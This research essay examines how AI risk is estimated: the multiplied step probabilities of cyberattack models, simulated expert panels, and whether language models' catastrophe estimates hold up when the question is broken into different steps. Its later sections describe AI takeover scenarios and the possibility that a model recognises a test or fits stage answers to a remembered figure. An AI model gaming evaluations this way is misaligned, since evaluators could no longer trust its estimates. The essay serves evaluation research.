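expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year.

The 2% is itself the product of the probabilities of an attack's successive steps, all of which must succeed. The researchers choose the steps from a standard list of 14, leaving out any whose failure would not end the attack and any that would count the same obstacle twice. They estimate every factor first for attackers without AI, mainly from records of past attacks, and then for attackers with AI systems of increasing ability. They measure a system's ability by the hardest task it can solve on a standard test of hacking skill.

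A security expert reviews each set of figures without using AI. To test whether a reviewer would simply approve what he saw, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for those three, and he objected to all three.

The estimates go into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. Arrows run from the test scores to the steps, and from the steps to the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Each estimate has a range, so a computer draws one value for every quantity, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to get a range for the total. Each draw uses the answers of a single panel member, which avoids the problem with multiplying the superforecasters' medians.

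The network could also include a term for side routes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying the step probabilities is exact if each one is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues condition only on success at the previous step, and argue that this is enough because an attack fails if any step fails. That works if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. But they also say that the steps need not be in the order in which attackers take them, in which case the argument doesn't hold in general.

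They add that the AI's test score helps account for links between steps. A more capable AI makes every step easier, so steps tend to succeed together when nobody knows how capable it is. Knowing the score removes that reason for the link. An invented two-step attack shows how much of the link the score accounts for. The table gives the chance of completing each step, and all four combinations of AI and target are equally likely.

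| | Well-defended target | Poorly defended target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker AI | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Stronger AI | 30% | 90% | 60% |

Within each combination the two steps are independent, so the chance of completing both is 1%, 25%, 9% or 81%, which averages 29%. An estimator who ignores both the AI and the target multiplies 45% by 45% and gets 20%. An estimator who knows the AI's test score gets 9% for the weaker AI and 36% for the stronger, an average of 22.5%. Knowing the score therefore closes only about a quarter of the gap between 20% and 29%, and the rest comes from the target's defences, which the score doesn't measure.

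Each risk model also specifies the type of attacker and target, which removes some of this variation, but small companies still differ a lot in how well they protect themselves. The better remedy is to estimate the chance of the second step given that the first succeeded. With the stronger AI, success at the first step suggests poor defences and raises the chance of the second from 60% to 75%. Multiplying this by the first step's 60% gives the correct overall probability of 45%. A panel that updates too little on imagined successes, as Yudkowsky expects people to do, will give a figure closer to 36%.

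Assuming independence can also make a result too high. When either of two methods is enough to complete a step, the model treats them as independent, so two methods that each work 40% of the time give the step a 64% chance of success. If both work only against the same careless targets, the correct figure is 40%.

The model treats its four main factors as independent, which the team calls a limiting assumption in the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by SaferAI. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, 1% of attempts succeed and 100 groups attack. In the second, 3% succeed and the profits attract 300 groups. If each group makes one attempt, the average number of successes is five, but multiplying the average success rate by the average number of groups gives four. The team could model such links, but experts would then also have to estimate how strong they are.

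### Five simulated experts

The researchers asked people about only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. They approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, then discuss the estimates as a group and revise them. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* puts the cost at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. To save effort, the researchers kept the original value for any step that already had at least an 85% chance without AI. Three steps at 85% multiply to 61%, but they would multiply to 86% if AI raised each to 95%.

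For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five experts with different backgrounds, such as the leader of a team that companies hire to attack their own systems. For each estimate, the model worked out what an AI that can solve the given test task could do in a real attack. It then gave a first estimate, considered whether its range was too narrow or too wide, and gave a final estimate. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that such panels are cheap, fast and repeatable enough to supply thousands of estimates.

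Murray and colleagues ran four tests of the simulated experts before relying on them:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can the model tell how hard a hacking puzzle is from its description? | Its predictions of the fastest human team's time reflected the difficulty |
| Does an attack step become more likely to succeed as the AI solves harder tasks? | Yes |
| Do the estimates respond sensibly to a more skilled attacker or a better defence? | Yes |
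| Do the estimates match those of people? | They closely matched one of two groups of experts, in trend and reasoning |

Only the first test has known correct answers, which are times for solving puzzles. The other tests show that the estimates move in the right direction, but that could happen even if every estimate were double the correct value.

The researchers also checked whether the language model gave similar estimates when they described the same AI system by its score on one hacking test or on another. The answers were within 3.6 percentage points of each other, or 5.7% in relative terms, and the researchers concluded that the model was internally consistent. But this check compares two answers about the same step. It does not test whether the model's estimates for the steps multiply to its estimate of the overall risk. Small differences also compound, so if six steps each came out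 5.7% higher with one test than with the other, their product would be about 40% higher.

The results for the full ransomware model were less reassuring, because the simulated experts sometimes expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although their instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have responded to how relevant each task was to the step, or that their own ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong. The human experts' totals rose steadily with task difficulty, perhaps because the experts saw all the tasks side by side.

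The model's step probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total loss was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The disagreement about quantities could explain this gap by itself, because multiplying three factors that are each 70% lower gives a total 37 times lower. The model and the experts therefore agree most closely on the probabilities of the steps in the chain, though both could be making the same errors.

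In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. One reason was that the simulated experts thought it would get in the attackers' way. Another was the width of their ranges. For a quantity with lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b, the average is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose that without AI the most likely damage is $1 million, in a range from $0.5 million to $10 million, and the average is $2.4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely figure to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million, the average falls to $1.2 million. The model then halves the expected damage, even though the expert's higher figure was meant to show that AI makes attacks more damaging.

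### The missing direct estimate

A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that it would be more accurate to describe the AI to experts and ask them for the yearly damage directly. Experts who answer that question can allow for things the risk model leaves out, such as defenders spending more as their losses grow. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. The commenter thought this was a bad reason, because people who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree with the risk model that connects the steps. The team answered that these people might instead be imagining different attacks when asked for the total.

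Murray and colleagues also see drawbacks in narrow questions. Splitting a step into specific methods leaves out methods nobody listed. Experts may picture different mechanisms for different parts, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent attack. The researchers used rules of thumb to choose the number of steps, and neither paper reports testing whether merging or splitting steps would change the result.

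No one has compared the product with a direct estimate either. The team wrote in the comments that it would like to do this and use the direct figure to calibrate the detailed one, but lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Neither is much of an obstacle with simulated experts. In a new session, the same five could estimate what share of attempts succeed for the same attacker, target and level of AI. They could also give one probability for two adjacent steps together, which should equal the product of their separate answers. If eight steps at 60% multiply to 1.7% and the panel directly estimates 5%, the decomposition gap is 1.1, and using the direct estimate instead of the product triples the expected loss.

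*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put direct questions of this kind to 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, who estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several specified abilities.

### Direct answers and products where the outcome is known

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tests both direct answers and products on a smaller question: whether an AI agent has completed its task. It checks both against the outcome. To get the product, a language model reads the record of the agent's work and splits "the agent succeeded" into conditions that must all be true. It then scores each condition separately, and the scores are multiplied to give the estimate.

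In one case, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The conditions for the main objective, such as opening a case and notifying the employee, each scored 93% to 96%, but the product of these scores was 71%. Further conditions about system rules reduced the product to 58%. The agent succeeded, though one success doesn't show that 58% was too low.

Each added condition multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, so if the other scores stay fixed, the result can fall but not rise. A lower result is correct if the added condition is necessary and might fail when the others hold. But the model scores each condition without assuming the others hold. If two conditions each have a 95% chance and always hold or fail together, the product is about 90%, when the right answer is 95%.

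King and colleagues know that the conditions may be linked, but they multiply the scores anyway. The agent succeeds only if every condition holds, and an average would let high scores make up for a failed requirement. Without information about the links, the chance that all the conditions hold can only be narrowed to a range. For six conditions at 94.5% each, that range is 67% to 94.5%. The product gives a single figure, 71%, near the bottom of the range. It also requires no training data and did well in tests. On a set of office tasks, stated confidence typically differed from the actual success rate by 13 percentage points with the product, 28 with the lowest single score and 51 with the average score.

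The product was also better calibrated than direct answers, which were far too confident. With Qwen-3.8 27B, it cut the typical difference from 18 points to 9 on software tasks, from 49 to 13 on office tasks and from 41 to 11 on long tasks that required special skills. Much of this gain came from lower estimates. The product was hardly better than direct answers at telling successes from failures on the office and long tasks, and it was worse on the software tasks. A single correction to the direct answers, fitted to earlier tasks, reduced their typical difference to 16 points on the office tasks and 14 on the long tasks.

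With another model, multiplying lowered the estimates too much:

| Tasks | Agents' success rate | Average product, Qwen-3.8 27B | Average product, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| Office work | 39% | 39% | 15% |
| Long tasks with special skills | 49% | 48% | 40% |

On the office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's direct answers averaged about 97%, judging by their calibration error. That is roughly 3.9 too high in log-odds, while the average product of the stage probabilities is 1.3 too low. The product was closer, but both critics and defenders of multiplying stages could cite these answers.

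Unnecessary conditions may explain part of the shortfall. Three language models reviewed a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's lists for the office tasks and judged 20% to 35% of the conditions unnecessary for success. They judged even more of the conditions in Qwen's lists unnecessary, 36% to 58%, yet Qwen's average product matched the success rate. Qwen probably scored the individual conditions too high, which offset the effect of including unnecessary ones. If so, removing the unnecessary conditions from its lists would make its products less accurate.

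## Testing whether an AI's catastrophe estimate survives a change of steps

King and colleagues could compare a model's estimates with results, because every task in their tests either succeeded or failed. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, although language models readily estimate its probability. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access.

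| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

Estimates from models released since March 2026 agreed more closely than those from older models, but were no higher. Estimates rose with the model's price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates, but it raised the upper end of the range that models gave around them.

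Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements. The models probably echo what people have written about the risk, including published polls of experts, and developers' choices in training may have narrowed the answers further. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the explanations. Kauk also considers whether newer models agree because they have begun to understand their own abilities, but the data can't show this.

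The agreement also covers only one English wording of one question. A model that answers 10% might reach 3% or 20% if someone asked it for the probability of each step. Kauk did ask for the most likely cause, and 88% of answers named loss of control over AI. But a model that gave loss of control 4% and each of the other three causes 3% would name loss of control every time, and its causes would add up to 13%. Testing whether the 10% survives a different set of steps requires asking for the probability of each one.

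### Regrouped options in AI systems

Several studies from autumn 2026 asked AI systems about the same event with the options grouped differently. The questions were about short texts and images, and most of the systems were small models built to choose from a list. The results therefore show what can go wrong, but not how a frontier model would divide up a catastrophe.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 texts, each with three possible labels, only one of which was correct. For example, a passage might support a statement, contradict it or do neither. They asked about each label in a separate request. The three probabilities for a text should sum to 1. Those from Jev, one of the two classifiers in Joy's study, summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Those from the language model Qwen3.8-27B summed to 0.71 on average.

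The 0.71 depends on the researchers' method, which was to measure how likely Qwen's next word was to be "yes". When they asked Qwen to write down a probability instead, its three answers summed to about 1.03 on average, which is close to 1, but the individual answers were crude, and 70% of them were either 5% or 95%. A test of catastrophe estimates would normally use written probabilities, as Kauk did, and a model that answers this way would be poor at expressing a probability of 2% or 30% for a stage.

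Li and colleagues also asked for the probability that either of two labels applied. On average, Jev's answer was 14 percentage points lower than the sum of its answers for the two labels, and Qwen's was 4 points lower. Random variation explains little of Jev's incoherence. Its probabilities for a statement and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the sum was off by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times what its variation between identical requests would produce.

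Models that answer questions about pictures make a more striking version of the same kind of error. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) describes a model that was asked where the guitar was in a picture of a guitar and a dog. The model gave "upper left" a probability of 98%, with "center" and "bottom right" as the other options. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave it 31% and chose "center".

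This model gave 3,427 merged options an average of 11.5 points less than the sum of their members' probabilities. In 31% of cases, the merged option got at least 5 points less than its most probable member had received alone. The shortfall was 5.4 points in the largest model of the same family.

Fox and Clemen found that people's probabilities are pulled towards equal shares, but this can't explain the guitar example. An equal share of two options is 50%, so a pull towards it from 98% would never reach 31%. The average of the members' probabilities predicted the merged option's probability better than their sum did. Carlson and Yates suspected that people who rate "A or B" as less likely than A are also averaging. If a model judged "an AI catastrophe from any cause" this way, four causes at 4% each would produce a total near 4% instead of 16%.

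Jev showed one part of the unpacking effect found in people, in that its separate answers added up to too much. But neither Jev nor Qwen gave an event a higher probability when the description named the possibilities it covers. With three labels, "A or B" and "not C" describe the same event, but Jev rated "A or B" 5 points lower than "not C", and Qwen rated it 6 points lower, which is the opposite of what support theory predicts. A tester therefore can't assume that naming the causes of a catastrophe will raise a model's estimate, or use results from people to correct for the effect.

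Joy's study of label hierarchies tested larger groups by having Jev and Laya sort customer requests. The probability of each broad subject should have equalled the sum of the probabilities of the specific purposes within it. To make the two sets of answers agree, Joy would have had to move an average of 35% of Jev's probability from one subject to another, and 59% of Laya's. Repeating a request moved only about 2% of Jev's probability among the purposes, so most of Jev's disagreement came from the change of question.

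### Designing the test

All the questions in a test of a catastrophe estimate must be about the same event. Kauk's question sets no date and covers both extinction and a lasting loss of power, so two ways of breaking it into steps could easily cover different events. A more precise question is whether, by the end of 2050, more than a tenth of humanity will die within a five-year period, with AI as the main cause.

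The tester then breaks the event down in several ways. One version might have two stages and another six. Others could divide the event by its main cause or by the decade in which it happens. The decade version needs care because each answer may assume that no such catastrophe has happened earlier. If so, three decades at 4% each give a total of 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, rather than the 12% from adding them.

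Before asking the system anything, someone has to check that the breakdowns all cover the same event. One practical way is to write a few dozen short imaginary histories and have people who haven't seen the estimates decide where each one belongs in every breakdown. Suppose that in one history, terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills two billion people in 2041. It should count exactly once in each breakdown, perhaps under "misuse" in the list of causes and under "side routes" in the six-stage version. A history in which the same thing happens in 2052 should not count in any of them, because it comes too late. If a history counts twice in one breakdown, or counts in only some of them, the questions contain a mistake that would otherwise look like the model's.

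If a catastrophe could happen without going through every stage in a breakdown, the breakdown also needs a question about routes that skip stages. Each question should repeat the full definition of the event, as Li and colleagues did with their labels, so that the meaning of "catastrophe" is always explicit.

The tester should ask each question in a separate conversation and keep the background text the same. When Andrews and Sarkar told a model to follow a particular forecasting procedure, its answers became much less coherent, and giving it a relevant news headline had a similar effect. If only the six-stage questions included forecasting advice, the advice could create a gap that the tester would wrongly attribute to the stages.

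Finally, the tester asks each question in several wordings and compares the spread between the different ways of dividing up the catastrophe with the variation caused by rewording, corrected as in Potash's study. A direct question, two questions for a two-stage split, six for a six-stage split, one about side routes, four about causes and three about periods make 17 questions, or 170 conversations with ten wordings each. That would be too many for a panel of experts, but Kauk ran 3,330 queries in a single day.

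### An invented example

Suppose a tester asks a language model how likely the 2050 event is. The numbers below are invented, and the example leaves out the breakdown by decade.

The first stage of the two-stage version is the probability that an AI-caused disaster kills at least a million people by the end of 2050. The second is the probability, given such a disaster, that one kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least a million people, so no path to the larger disaster skips the first stage.

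The six-stage version follows one scenario. Developers build AI systems that do nearly all work better than people, and companies and governments give these systems wide control. Some of the systems pursue aims that nobody intended and cause a disaster that kills at least a million people. People fail to regain control, and more than a tenth of humanity dies. The last version covers four main causes: AI systems acting against everyone's wishes, deliberate misuse by people, war and accidents.

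| Way of asking | Average answers | Total | Decomposition gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | | 10% | |
| Two necessary stages | 50% × 24% | 12% | −0.20 |
| Six stages plus side routes | 80% × 80% × 50% × 50% × 70% × 70% + 1% | 8.8% | +0.14 |
| Four causes | 8% + 3% + 2% + 1% | 14% | −0.38 |

The totals range from 8.8% to 14%, a difference of about 0.5 in log-odds, which makes the highest odds 1.7 times the lowest. Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates differed by 4.1 in log-odds, so the choice of steps affects this system's estimate far less than those two people's differing beliefs affected theirs.

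Whether the 0.5 is real depends on the noise. Kauk's reliability figures imply that one model's answers to an identical question vary by roughly 4 percentage points from run to run. Around an estimate of 10%, that is about 0.4 in log-odds. If the four totals were really equal, each had noise of size s, and the tester averaged over k wordings, the totals would differ by more than

3.63 × s / √k

only one time in twenty. With s = 0.4 and five wordings, this limit is 0.65, so a range of 0.5 could easily be noise. With ten wordings the limit falls to 0.46, and the tester would have some evidence of persistent incoherence. In practice each total needs its own measure of noise, because a product of six answers may vary more than a single answer.

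The product of the six stages is 7.8%, almost the same as the 8% for AI systems acting against everyone's wishes. The other three causes (misuse, war and accidents) add up to 6%, but the model gave only 1% to side routes when it estimated by stages. That gap accounts for nearly all of the difference between 8.8% and 14%. The model may have given these causes too little when they weren't named, as people did with the pruned fault tree, or too much when each had its own question. The totals alone can't show which explanation is right, but the tester could ask one more question, for the combined probability of the three.

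### Recalling a total and fitting the stages

A system could pass this test without assessing the risk at all. It might recall a well-known figure, such as 10%, and choose stage probabilities that multiply to it. For two stages, it could use 50% and 20% in either order.

Two economists have done something similar openly. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide AI doom into four questions. Does AI that can do all valuable work better than people arrive (p₁)? If so, does it take over the important decisions (p₂)? If it takes over, are its goals wrong from the start (p₃)? If they are right at first, does it fail to correct them when circumstances change (p₄)? There are two paths to doom:

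P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

They knew of no expert estimates for these four probabilities, so they guessed values that would roughly reproduce the totals that well-known people had given in public. They warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. Three of their sets give similar totals:

| AI arrives | It takes over | Goals wrong from the start | Goals go wrong later | P(doom) | Implied chance of a takeover |
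|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 80% |

The last column, which follows from the first two, shows how different these views are. In one, a takeover is very likely but usually ends well, and in another it is unlikely but usually ends badly. You can't tell from the total which view a person holds. Growiec and Prettner point out that the difference matters because the scenarios lead to different amounts of economic growth and human welfare.

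Two papers give some reason to expect language models to work backwards in this way. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that a model with limited computing time will tend to reason less when it is already confident, and to discount reasoning that contradicts its answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) cites evidence that models can produce explanations for answers they have memorised, and warns that a model that sees the target answer while writing its reasoning will anchor on it. Neither paper is about catastrophe estimates, so this risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

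Asking about each step in a separate conversation makes it harder for a model to fit its answers to a predetermined overall estimate. A model asked only about step four can't choose a probability that produces that estimate unless its answers to the other five steps are predictable. But it may have memorised a whole published set of steps and probabilities. If the tester used Carlsmith's six premises, the model could repeat his numbers across separate conversations, and they would multiply to his 5% each time. The tester should therefore write new sets of steps.

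It also helps to compare the two sets of stages at an intermediate point. In the invented example, the first four of the six stages end with a disaster that kills a million people, and the chance of all four happening is 16%. The two-stage version gives a disaster of that size, by any route, a 50% chance. Both can be right only if the remaining 34% comes from disasters outside the scenario. Since side routes have only a 1% chance of leading to the full catastrophe, just 3% of those other disasters would grow that large, compared with 49% of the ones in the scenario. The tester can ask the model how likely the other disasters are and how often each kind would grow into the full catastrophe. If the model had fitted each set of stages to a remembered 10%, there would be no reason to expect its answers to match these figures, even though its totals agreed perfectly.

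Changing the end date can also reveal a recalled total. If a constant yearly risk starting in 2027 adds up to 10% by the end of 2050, it adds up to about 4% by the end of 2035 and 28% by the end of 2100. The risk need not be constant, so other answers can be reasonable. But giving 10% for all three dates implies that no risk remains after 2035, and the model's answer should match that when it is asked about later years. This test would miss a model that has learned to adjust a recalled figure for the date.

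Telling the model to ignore published estimates is unlikely to work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions from before and after the end of their training data, and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets. Instead, it closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy, and 33% for questions about politics and world affairs, perhaps because the models had seen those events discussed so often. Models have also often seen discussions of famous estimates of AI doom.

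Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the problem. The forecasts benefited from information after the cutoff, but almost none of the reasoning mentioned it. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned such information slightly less often but had larger gaps. Similarly, 82% of Kauk's explanations mention no polls or experts, but this is only weak evidence that those answers were independent of them.

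*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the same weakness in ordinary forecasting tests, where a model can copy the odds from a prediction market. It proposes scoring how much a system improves on the human crowd, but this requires questions with known outcomes. For catastrophe estimates, Kauk suggests testing whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. That would be the most direct test of recall, but it requires training a new model, and some estimates would probably remain in the data because they appear in so many books, interviews and posts. Removing them all could also remove many of the arguments that a good estimate should reflect.

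### Recognising the test or training for it

A system might also recognise the test, because a question about the fourth stage of an AI catastrophe is unusual. If it has memory across conversations, it could look up its answers about the other stages. The tester can switch off memory and web search, mix the questions with unrelated forecasts and spread them over several days. Disguising the subject is harder. Potash could replace real names with invented ones, but disguising AI and humanity would also remove most of the knowledge the estimate depends on.

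A more serious difficulty is that training can make a system coherent without making it better informed. Noh and colleagues retrained five vision models on questions with options reordered, merged, split, removed or added. They trained each model's answers towards a single set of target probabilities, in which the target for a merged option was the sum of the targets for the options it combined. In the smallest model, the average share of probability in the wrong group fell from 14.8% to 5.8%.

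These targets mixed the correct answers with the model's own original answers. In another version, Noh and colleagues left out the correct answers. The model became just as coherent, with 5.5% in the wrong group, but it chose the right option 64.3% of the time instead of 67.1%. A developer who trained a model on carvings of an AI catastrophe would also have to do without the correct answers, because nobody has them. Training could make all the carvings agree on 10% because the model started near 10%, whether or not that was a sensible estimate.

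Training for consistency can improve accuracy when outcomes are available. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to reconcile related forecasts by GPT-5.1. They rewarded it for accuracy on questions with known outcomes, for consistency and for staying close to the original forecasts. On new questions, it reduced the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure. Without access to GPT-5.1's reasoning, it reduced the Brier score by only 2.7%. A model can also compare the reasoning behind catastrophe forecasts, but there are no outcomes to train it on, so a developer would have to hope that what it learned from elections and prices carries over.

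The obvious protection is to test the AI with sets of steps that its developer has never seen. Consistency learned on one kind of question doesn't always extend to others, as the adjustments in ArbitrageForecaster showed. Noh and colleagues trained their models only on options joined by "or". With "one of" or "either", the share of probability in the wrong group was still below 7%, but with a slash between the options it was 11.7%. They did not test options that, like "an AI catastrophe", name a broader event without listing its members. An example would be "left half" instead of "upper left or lower left".

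New ways of dividing a catastrophe into steps also offer limited protection. There are only so many natural ones, and a developer could have a language model generate thousands for training. A system trained on enough of them might pass tests on divisions it had never seen. Its probabilities would then really be coherent, and anyone acting on them could stop worrying about how the question was divided. But the tester would have learned very little about whether the total probability was right.
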